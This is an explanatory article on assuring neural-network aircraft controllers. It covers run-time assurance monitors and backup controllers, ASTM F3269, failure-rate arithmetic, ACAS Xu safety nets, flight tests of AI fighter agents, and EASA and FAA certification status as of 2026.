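Few aircraft have a recoverable region that fits in one formula. Lal, McKinnis and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller*, computed one for a small fixed-wing aircraft with eight state variables. Its backup is a linear quadratic regulator, a conventional controller that moves the control surfaces in proportion to the aircraft's deviation x from steady flight. With a linear model of the aircraft, the two together obey

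ẋ = Cx

where C is a fixed matrix. The computation has three steps:

1. Choose a safe zone S in which the backup is known to work. Lal and colleagues took theirs from earlier flights without problems. It allows, for example, deviations of 15 feet per second in speed, 5 degrees in angle of attack and 45 degrees in bank.
2. Run the equation backwards from S, as ẋ = −Cx, for several durations up to a limit T. Each resulting set contains the states that the backup brings into S after exactly that long.
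3. Combine these sets with S. The result is the recoverable zone.

In one dimension, if the backup controller gives ẋ = −x and S runs from −1 to 1, the deviation shrinks by a factor of e^0.35 ≈ 1.42 over a time of 0.35. A limit of T = 0.35 therefore extends the zone to ±1.42.

Extra states would make the zone unsafe, as with FABRIC's sets for reaching a goal, because the monitor would rely on the backup to recover from them. A missing state only makes the switch happen too early. Lal and colleagues therefore used an under-approximation, which step 2 gives when it skips the intermediate durations.

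The zone guarantees that the backup returns the aircraft to S within T, but it doesn't restrict what happens on the way. The design even permits a stall if the aircraft recovers in time. This is a weakness because the linear model describes small deviations from steady flight and assumes that lift rises with angle of attack, which is no longer true in a stall. The model is therefore least reliable in the states that step 2 adds.

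Lal and colleagues tested the switch with hardware in the loop. The aircraft's own computers ran the controllers and the switching code, along with equations that simulated the flight. The switch would hardly ever have acted on ordinary patterns, because the network had trained on a similar model. So they used an irregular course with sharp turns and flew about one lap for each value of T.

| T | Steps flown by the network | Steps flown by the backup | Backup's share |
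|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,181 | 220 | 6.5% |
| 0.15 | 3,269 | 132 | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | 3,295 | 106 | 3.1% |
| 0.35 | 3,345 | 56 | 1.6% |

The larger zone gave the network more time in control, as intended, since the goal is a network that can learn in flight. The larger zone doesn't make the aircraft safer, and one lap per setting gives little evidence of how often the switch would fail.

The practical problems they report are probably more useful to other engineers than the table. A delay can cause the switch to evaluate a state that the aircraft has already left, so they rewrote the code in C++ and ran parts of it in parallel. Cheap sensors can't measure angle of attack or sideslip, so a Kalman filter has to estimate them by combining a model with other measurements. After a large disturbance the filter's estimate can diverge rapidly, so the monitor may have an inaccurate estimate of the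 aircraft's state just when it needs to act.

### The ASTM F3269 architecture

The standards organisation ASTM International turned this arrangement into a standard practice, F3269, first published in 2017. It divides the system into five parts:

- the complex function, which here is the neural network;
- an input manager, which checks the sensor data before the other parts use them;
- the safety monitor;
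- the switch;
- one or more recovery functions, such as levelling the wings or landing at once.

Developers assure the four parts around the complex function to the level that the hazard requires. These parts can be ordinary software with requirements, traceable code and meaningful coverage, so developers can verify them with methods that fail on a neural network. The network itself can have a lower level of assurance because the design assumes that it will sometimes be wrong.

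A taxiing aircraft shows what the monitor needs. Suppose the aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second and the backup brakes to a stop in 10 metres with the wheels straight. If the network may keep control for another second first, the aircraft covers 15 metres in all. On a runway whose edge is 10 metres from the centreline, it is recoverable if

|p| + 15 sin |θ| < 10

where p is its offset and θ its heading, pointing outwards. At 30 degrees, the network can keep control only within 2.5 metres of the centreline. The monitor must get p and θ from something other than the network's camera, for example satellite navigation. Otherwise glare that shifts the network's estimate could also convince the monitor that the aircraft is on course.

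*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer et al., 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration based on F3269. The system used several different monitors around a camera-guided network and kept the aircraft safe when the network was defective. This is evidence that the mechanism works on the defects tested, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. Taxiing is also an easy case for a backup, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

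### One failure in a million demands

Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once per 1,000 hours. Each such command is a demand on the monitor and backup. If they fail to deal with a fraction q of the demands, the system fails at a rate of

10⁻³ × q per hour

To meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, q can be at most 10⁻⁶, or one failure in a million demands.

By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million demands without a failure. Waiting for the network to produce them would take 3 billion hours, the same as testing the network alone. Engineers can instead feed bad commands into the switch on purpose, and at one per second, three million take 35 days. The artificial errors have to resemble real ones, which is hard to show for a network. But engineers can also prove properties of a simple monitor and backup, which is the strongest argument for run-time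 assurance.

Multiplying the network's error rate by the probability that the monitor or backup fails is valid only if these failures are independent of the network's errors. Suppose the network and monitor both rely on a sensor that gives misleading data once per 100,000 hours, and that the bad data make the network descend while the monitor detects no fault. The system's failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹, however good the monitor's software is.

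The network and the backup can fail together even if they share no components. Strong gusts, for example, might cause network errors and also make recovery harder for the backup. If the network makes 10⁻³ errors per hour, and only 1% of them occur in conditions where the backup fails one time in a hundred, those errors alone contribute 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. This kind of link exists in Lal and colleagues' system, where the disturbance that makes the backup necessary also causes the Kalman filter to fail, so the monitor can't detect the problem.

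### False switches and switching back

A monitor can also reject a command that was safe. This costs performance, and it puts the aircraft in the hands of a backup that may itself fail. Let N be the number of dangerous commands per hour, F the number of false switches per hour, m the probability that the monitor misses a dangerous command, and b the probability that the backup fails once it has control. For small probabilities,

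failures per hour ≈ N(m + b) + Fb

If the monitor checks one command per second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000, F is 0.36 per hour. With b = 10⁻⁶, false switches alone cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 360 times the limit, even if the monitor catches every unsafe command. Reducing F to one per 1,000 hours requires no more than one wrong rejection in 3.6 million checks.

A backup controller can create a hazard even when it works as designed. A pull-up can take the aircraft into traffic above, and a taxiing aircraft that brakes unnecessarily may stop on an active runway. Engineers can't keep adding margin until the monitor misses nothing, because more margin causes more false switches to the backup. Computing a larger recoverable region is a better remedy, provided that the aircraft can recover from the added states.

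The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. Lal and colleagues' switch selects the controller again at every step, so the network regains control as soon as its next command looks acceptable. It may then steer the aircraft straight back to the edge of the zone. The aircraft stays recoverable at each step, but it can remain outside S for much longer than T, because the guarantee of return within T assumes that the backup keeps control until the aircraft reaches S. A designer can avoid this by making the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for taking it away. In the descent example, the backup might keep control until the aircraft is level and above 600 feet.

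### Safety nets for collision avoidance

For a network that imitates a table, developers can find its wrong answers before the flight and store the right ones. The earlier safety-net project for ACAS Xu did this with boxes of inputs and formal solvers. Christensen and colleagues built a simpler, open-source version for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two reduced relatives of the ACAS X systems:

1. Train the networks to reproduce the table's advisory at every grid point.
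2. Run them at every grid point, and store the correct advisory wherever they are wrong.
3. In flight, round the measured state to the nearest grid point. Use the stored advisory if there is one, and the network's if there isn't.

The training set contains every input the networks will ever receive after rounding, so overfitting, normally a fault, is desirable here. The combined system gives the table's advisory at every grid point even if the networks are poor, because their errors only make the list of corrections longer.

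The guarantee does not establish that the advisory suits an aircraft between grid points. The HorizontalCAS grid has no points between 40,000 and 48,000 feet, and its angles are 9 degrees apart. The system therefore treats an intruder 43,900 feet away as if it were 40,000 feet away, and can misplace it by 4.5 degrees, or about 3,100 feet sideways at 40,000 feet. The original tables handle this by interpolating between scores, but the safety nets keep only the advisories. The box version proved agreement over continuous regions, which is a stronger result. However, Bak and Tran's backward search needs this kind of rounding, so a closed-loop proof might be feasible.

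The table lists memory use in MiB (one MiB is about 1.05 million bytes). The last row is calculated from the grid sizes.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 | 1.44 |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 | 221.40 |
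| Safety net in total | 4.76 | 222.83 |
| Plain table with one byte per grid point | 2.1 | 34.8 |

Christensen and colleagues compare their memory totals with the 4,096 MiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS. The comparison is unfair because the full system covers far more situations. On the same grid, a plain list of advisories uses less memory than either safety net.

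Most of the VerticalCAS total comes from an inefficient format that uses about 280 bytes per correction. Christensen and colleagues describe a format that needs only 17, which would reduce the total to an estimated 20 MiB. At that size, the list of corrections is smaller than a table with one byte per grid point if the networks are wrong at fewer than one grid point in 17. VerticalCAS easily meets this condition. But any of its nine advisories fits in half a byte, so the plain table could also shrink, to 17.4 MiB.

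A safety net might save memory at full size. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the real ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points, so a table with one byte per point would need 1.2 GB. If a network were wrong at only 0.35% of those points, as in HorizontalCAS, the corrections would need roughly 90 MB at 21 bytes each (13 bytes as in HorizontalCAS, plus 8 for the two aircraft speeds). Nobody has shown that a network can be that accurate on the full problem. Even if one were, the system has 40 such parts and would need several gigabytes, while the flight management computer that Christensen and colleagues cite has 512 MB.

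The system needs one advisory per second, and a desktop processor computed one in about 20 microseconds for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS, so speed isn't an obstacle.

### Flight test as a method

A simulation leaves out whatever its developers didn't know about the aircraft. Flight tests include the real sensors, delays and airframe, but they are dangerous and expensive, so test teams proceed in stages. They begin in simulation, move to the real computers on the ground, and then fly the modified aircraft with the new controller switched off. Next, they fly with the controller switched on, at first near the middle of the aircraft's envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which it may operate. After each flight, they compare the result with the prediction and move towards the edge of the envelope if the two agree.

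Envelope expansion relies on behaviour changing gradually. If a conventional aircraft flies well at 300 and 350 knots, it will probably fly well at 325. This inference is weaker for a neural network, because its command can change abruptly with a tiny change in state, as when ACAS Xu switches from advising a left turn to advising a right turn. An aircraft flown by a neural network could therefore receive a bad command at 325 knots even if it flew well at 300 and 350.

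A safety pilot watches the controller and takes over if necessary. In F3269 terms, the pilot acts as the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Because an alert pilot would prevent most accidents, their absence is poor evidence that the network is safe. Better evidence comes from how often the pilot took over, why, and what the network would have done otherwise. Even with no takeovers, 100 flight hours with an unchanged controller would only put an upper bound of about 3% per hour on the takeover rate.

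Flight tests can reveal problems that mathematical analysis can miss. In NASA's modified F-15, pilots tested an adaptive neural network with one half of the horizontal tail frozen to simulate a failure. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported for NASA in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch but caused a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. Tiwari's later proof for this type of controller could not have revealed the problem, because its equations do not include a pilot who reacts to the aircraft's motion.

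### Fighters flown by neural networks

Since then, developers have let learned controllers, which they call agents, fly fighters in simulated combat. The developers' announcements include few figures relevant to safety.

| Aircraft and date | Figures published | Figures missing from the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, August 2026 | 8 flights, 27 intercepts | Attempts, failures, pilot takeovers |
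| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | None on performance | Flights, hours, pilot takeovers |
| Gripen E, May and June 2025 | 3 flights, a result of "50/50" | Number of engagements, pilot takeovers |
| Gripen E, November 2026 | None on performance | Flights, results, pilot takeovers |

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses as a flying laboratory. According to DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, earlier flights proved that an agent could pilot it in a dogfight. The DARPA programme manager told Aerospace America that the agents in those flights had "perfect" information and engaged with simulations instead of live sensors. The flights tested the agent's flying but gave little evidence of how it would handle a sensor that loses its target.

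Lockheed Martin (2026) describes a newer series of flights that removes part of this limitation. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an intercept. Engineers integrated the agents and tested them on the ground in three months. The company reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts. If every attempt succeeded, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 10% per attempt. One failed attempt in addition to the 27 intercepts would raise it to 16%.

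Both limits treat the intercepts as independent, although several took place on each flight, presumably in similar weather. Counting each flight as one trial gives a limit of 31% for eight successes. Even if they were complete, these figures would be weak evidence about safety, because an agent could miss every target and still fly safely, or reach every target while passing dangerously close to it.

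VENOM is a programme to equip ordinary F-16s so that agents can fly them. The modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes a build-up that followed the usual order. Simulation began in 2024, and months of ground tests covered the engines and systems. The modified aircraft first flew in June 2026 to check that it worked safely with the new equipment, and an agent took control in July. Aerospace America reports that on the July flight a test pilot took off, handed over to the agent and later took control back to land.

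The plan is to continue from basic manoeuvres to one-against-one combat, first within visual range and then beyond it, and later to two against two and four against four. Each stage adds aircraft, which create conditions that the earlier flights didn't test. A good record in one-against-one combat is therefore weak evidence about the risk of collision among eight aircraft.

Uncrewed aircraft have no safety pilot on board. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) flew its own learned algorithms for three hours on one such jet, the XQ-58A. AFRL says the mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework", which makes it closer to run-time assurance than the piloted tests were. The most useful number to know would be how often those layers had to intervene.

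In Sweden, Saab flew Centaur, an agent from the defence company Helsing, on a Gripen E fighter. Saab (2025) reports three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. In the third, the agent faced a real Gripen D in beyond-visual-range combat. The team varied the starting distance and speed, and switched off data from the command system to test the agent without it. Taylor (2025), in *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter*, reports that a safety pilot was on board and that the agent issued fire commands. Saab, however, says that the agent told the pilot when to fire, which leaves the decision with the pilot.

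The project reached its first flight less than five months after it started. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a set of slides by Saab's head of advanced programmes, shows a new version of the agent every week, each with about 30 years of simulated experience. These hours measure how much the agent practised, not how reliable it became, because an agent in training fails constantly and changes as a result. If a finished controller ran for the same 30 years (263,000 hours) without failing, that would support a limit of about one failure in 88,000 hours, at least in the simulator. Weekly versions also make it harder to build up a flight record, because hours flown by one version don't count directly towards the next.

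Nilsson calls the flight the world's first of an AI in a "fully certified series aircraft" in controlled airspace. That certification applies to the aircraft. For the agent, the slides mention a permit to fly, which allows a test but doesn't establish that the agent could fly without a pilot to take over. The slides answer the question "Who won?" with "50/50…in May", which doesn't give the number of engagements.

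In November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Airforce Technology reports that the agents trained in simulation and then controlled the aircraft autonomously in beyond-visual-range scenarios. Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. The company says its agents could assist a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside a crewed one. The uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic backup to replace the safety pilot. Data from piloted flights can help engineers design that backup if the team records every takeover and the aircraft's state at that moment.

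## How regulators combine the evidence

A permit to fly lets a crew test a network while a pilot stands ready to take over. For routine civil service, the network's maker needs a certificate, which requires an aviation authority to accept evidence for every safety requirement. The applicant breaks the safety claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, such as a proof, an estimated failure probability or a flight record, because no formula combines these. The authority's engineers then audit the connections between the claims and the evidence.

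EASA's method for doing this with machine learning is called learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it means planned work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the network performs as required on new and disturbed inputs. Developers can't trace requirements to individual weights, so under learning assurance they trace requirements to data, the data to a specific trained network, and that network to the onboard program.

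### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw software development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm goes up through tests that check each stage on the left. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. The first V goes down from the network's requirements through data and training, then up to verification of the trained network on the developer's own computers. Developers freeze the network at the middle peak, where the two Vs meet. The second V goes down into flight software and hardware, then up to verification of the installed system.

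A collision-avoidance requirement can illustrate the steps. Suppose an unmanned aircraft flies at 200 feet per second towards an intruder at the same height, which flies at 185. They must not come within 500 feet of each other. A turn of 3 degrees per second achieves this only if it starts when they are at least about 3,800 feet apart, some ten seconds before they would meet. Engineers might therefore require the following of the network:

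with a head-on intruder 5,000 to 8,000 feet away, never advise "clear of conflict"

The lower limit leaves about three seconds for late sensor data and a slow response.

The developer first defines the operational design domain (ODD). Here it would include the speeds, the minimum range at which the sensor detects traffic, the largest sensor error and the interval between advisories. These limits determine which inputs a solver must cover and which flights a simulator should generate.

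Engineers also have to validate the requirement at this stage. As with most open-loop properties, meeting it doesn't by itself make the closed loop safe. A proved control envelope is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a trained network, and engineers can compare their requirements with its rule.

The data requirements come next. If the network imitates a lookup table, as the ACAS Xu networks do, its examples should include every grid point between 5,000 and 8,000 feet, with the advisories copied correctly. EASA's guidance has objectives for defining data quality and verifying the data against that definition. The evidence consists of counts, label checks and comparisons with recorded traffic. This step matters far more for a camera network, because the images are the only description of what the network may see. The MLEAP project's difficulty measuring representativeness therefore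 affects camera networks most.

Training adds little evidence by itself. The developer records the network's layout, the loss function, the software versions and the settings, so that an auditor can trace the frozen weights to one training run. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment. An applicant who wants credit for that environment has to qualify its tools by showing that they are dependable enough for the purpose. Robust training would normally earn credit only by improving the verification results.

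Solvers, searches for counterexamples and statistical tests all help verify the trained model. The developer has to measure performance on independent data and give a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. For the example requirement, a solver can check every input in the stated range, which is stronger evidence than any generalisation bound. The developer of a camera network has to rely on a statistical bound instead and justify its assumptions.

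In the implementation step, programmers convert the network into code for the flight computer. DO-178C still applies to that code, even though one test may cover all of it. The developer also has to show that the conversion hasn't made the network worse. Suppose the solver proved that "clear of conflict" always scores worse than some other advisory by at least 0.01, and rounding on the flight computer changes each score by at most 0.0001. The gap can shrink by no more than 0.0002, so the requirement still holds on board.

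Verification of the deployed model then checks whether the aircraft runs that function, and runs it in time. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that examining the software or the hardware separately cannot settle this. Engineers replay test encounters on the installed computer, compare its advisories with the frozen network's, and measure delays. Closed-loop proofs, simulations and flight tests provide evidence that the system meets its 500-foot requirement, as long as recorded flights agree with the aircraft model. This stage also includes tests of any run-time monitor.

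A failure late in the process can force the developer to repeat much of the earlier work. New weights must be verified again from the middle of the W onwards, and after a change of flight computer the developer must analyse which objectives to meet again. The original certificate doesn't automatically cover either change.

### What a proof can earn credit for

DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use mathematical analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption behind it. If nobody independently checks a tool's output, the tool needs qualification. EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully verifies their results.

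Rounding errors and solver bugs make these conditions hard for neural-network verifiers to meet. Proof certificates could help, because a short program that checks them should be easier to qualify than a large solver.

DO-333 also gives developers an alternative to structural coverage, but they must then show that their requirements are complete, meaning they specify an output for every input. The ten hand-written ACAS Xu properties fall far short of this. The whole lookup table comes much closer as a specification, at least at the grid points. A complete specification for a camera network would have to give the right answer for every possible image.

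Developers can use DO-333 as it stands for a monitor or backup controller written as ordinary code. How it applies to trained weights is less settled. A proof about the trained network can support the fourth step of the W, and a closed-loop proof can support the system requirement, but neither removes the need to test on the flight computer. The draft standard for machine learning discusses formal methods, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them as a means of compliance that EASA is still exploring. An applicant therefore has to agree with the authority on how much credit a proof about a network will receive, preferably before doing the work.

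### What the European documents cover

EASA classifies AI systems by the role people keep, on a scale separate from design assurance levels A to E. A network that advises a pilot is AI Level 1. One that turns the aircraft automatically under human oversight is Level 2, and one that flies with little or no human intervention in real time is Level 3. EASA warned in a 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. In the head-on example, a remote pilot would have about three seconds to notice a missing advisory and begin a turn.

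On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The rules cover AI Levels 1 and 2, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Supervised learning trains a network on examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in examples without them.

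Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, had also not yet appeared. It will adapt the general framework to individual parts of aviation. This is a large job because EASA's list of rules to amend includes regulations on pilot licensing, air traffic management, aerodromes and other areas, as well as all related certification specifications.

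Until those rules exist, EASA handles each project through special conditions and certification review items, which set requirements for that project alone. The technical basis is Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024. EASA cautions in the foreword that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The paper's worked examples, which include automatic taxiing with Boeing and camera-based landing guidance with the Swiss company Daedalean, apply the guidelines only in part.

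In June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 applications (EASA, 2026). The first addition matters for the fighter agents and other controllers that learn by trial and error. A developer can train such a controller in a simulator and then freeze its weights, so it need not keep learning in flight. EASA's announcement doesn't mention controllers that keep learning after installation.

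The detailed process standard comes from a joint committee of EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, and SAE International, its American partner. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025) limits the first issue to offline supervised learning and design assurance Level C or below. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

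That presentation gave June 2026 as the publication target. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. It also listed a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027.

| Document | Latest known status | Covers | Leaves out |
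|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Mainly offline supervised learning, AI Levels 1 and 2 | Full treatment of reinforcement learning; AI Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Awaiting responses to comments, September 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, AI Levels 1 and 2 | AI Level 3 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI Level 3 | No mention of learning in flight in the announcement |
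| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft, October 2026 | Offline supervised learning up to design assurance Level C | Reinforcement learning; learning in flight; Levels A and B |

The technique used to train the ACAS Xu networks meets these criteria because it was supervised learning from a table, but the technique used in NASA's adaptive F-15 controller does not. A developer might train an agent by reinforcement learning and then use supervised learning to train a second network to imitate it. That would technically comply with the draft standard, but the developer would have to show that the agent's decisions were correct enough to serve as training data, which is nearly the same problem as verifying the agent.

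Criticality is a bigger obstacle for ACAS Xu. A collision avoidance system whose wrong advice could bring two aircraft together would probably need Level A or B. EASA has said it won't initially accept machine-learning parts at those levels, and the standards committee hasn't agreed on guidance for them.

Run-time assurance may avoid this limit. For a catastrophic failure condition, ARP4754, the standard for assigning levels within a system, generally allows one of two independent parts to be at Level A and the other as low as Level C. A Level C network could then fly with a Level A monitor and backup. The applicant would have to prove that the two parts are independent, including with respect to any sensors they share. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that EASA does not grant a reduction simply because the network is part of a larger system.

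### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA began with applications instead of a general framework. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap says developers should use existing certification processes wherever those processes work and begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. The first approvals are to cover only learned AI. When an application raises a question that existing rules don't answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in a project-specific document called an issue paper.

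This route lets the FAA find out what evidence is useful before making it compulsory, but it leaves later applicants with little guidance to plan around. An FAA advisory subcommittee (2023) reported that uncertainty about certification made companies reluctant to put machine learning in new products. It asked for a roadmap detailed enough to show the order in which guidance would appear, including guidance on updating a network after certification.

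A published standard would give everyone the same objectives, and two authorities could accept the same evidence, as they do with DO-178C. But a committee that writes a standard before anyone has certified a product may ask for the wrong evidence. ED-324's delay also affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its rulemaking. The American manufacturers' association AIA wants authorities to recognise one another's findings and warns that moving too quickly could create rules nobody can harmonise. Its members would save money by certifying once, but they also know from experience what duplicate approvals cost.

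The two routes overlap in practice, since EASA is also working project by project until its rules are ready. FAA representatives take part in the standards work, and the FAA tested the W-shaped process in a research project with Daedalean on camera-based landing, which AVweb describes in *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*.

The deeper disagreement is about how much a good development process can prove. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers work and too little on the network they produce. It expects applicants to set requirements for, and then measure, six characteristics of the deployed network:

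- how closely its outputs match the specified ones;
- its behaviour inside and outside the ODD;
- its expected error on new inputs;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much its outputs change when an input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The FAA has a good case for measuring the product rather than relying on process. DO-178C relies on process because decades of experience link disciplined programming to reliable software, and no comparable record exists for training networks. But measurement has limits too. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a major-failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred simulators could run in about four months. The limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure takes 30 million hours. At Level C, statistical testing can provide much of the evidence if the simulator is realistic. At Levels A and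 B, developers also need proofs, a trustworthy process or an independent backup.

The United States is studying these higher levels. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates verification and validation methods for uses including autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. A study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), addresses a Level A function using Overarching Properties, an alternative to long lists of process objectives.

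Under this approach, an applicant must show that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. The third is especially hard to show for a neural network, because its weights encode behaviour that nobody specified. Both publications are research, not product approvals.

### What has been certified

No neural-network function in a safety-critical role is publicly known to have received civil certification. The furthest documented agreement concerns Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. It uses a small network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function as a trial because the pilot always decides the altitude and the function is only Level D.

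Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed, in an approved issue paper, on how this kind of evidence could show compliance. The normal assurance requirements still applied in full. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that existing processes can be used to certify machine learning. Their conclusion goes a little further than the agreement they describe, which settles how Collins may demonstrate compliance but doesn't establish that a finished product has complied.

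PilotEye, a more ambitious system from Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne, uses cameras to spot other aircraft, including gliders and drones that don't transmit their position, and alerts the pilot. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA validating the results at the same time. *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (Thurber, 2022) reported that the company expected certification in 2023.

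By June 2025, PilotEye and a helicopter version were expected to be certified to Level C at the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). The authorities had completed two of four audits. The first two usually cover planning and development, and the third covers verification, where a neural network differs most from ordinary software. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported in October 2025 that the third audit had begun that summer and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation.

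Daedalean's evidence follows the first part of the W. In Scerri's *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (2025), the company's chief executive explains that it trains the network on images from its own flights, verifies it on a separate dataset, and locks it before loading it into the aircraft. A locked network always gives the same output for the same image, so tests are repeatable, but the output can still be wrong.

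There appear to be no later reports of PilotEye being certified. The defence company Destinus has since bought Daedalean, whose civil aviation work is to continue, according to Aerospace Testing International. Certification would set a precedent for Level C and for camera data, but only a limited one for flight control, because PilotEye shows the pilot where the traffic is and the pilot chooses the manoeuvre.
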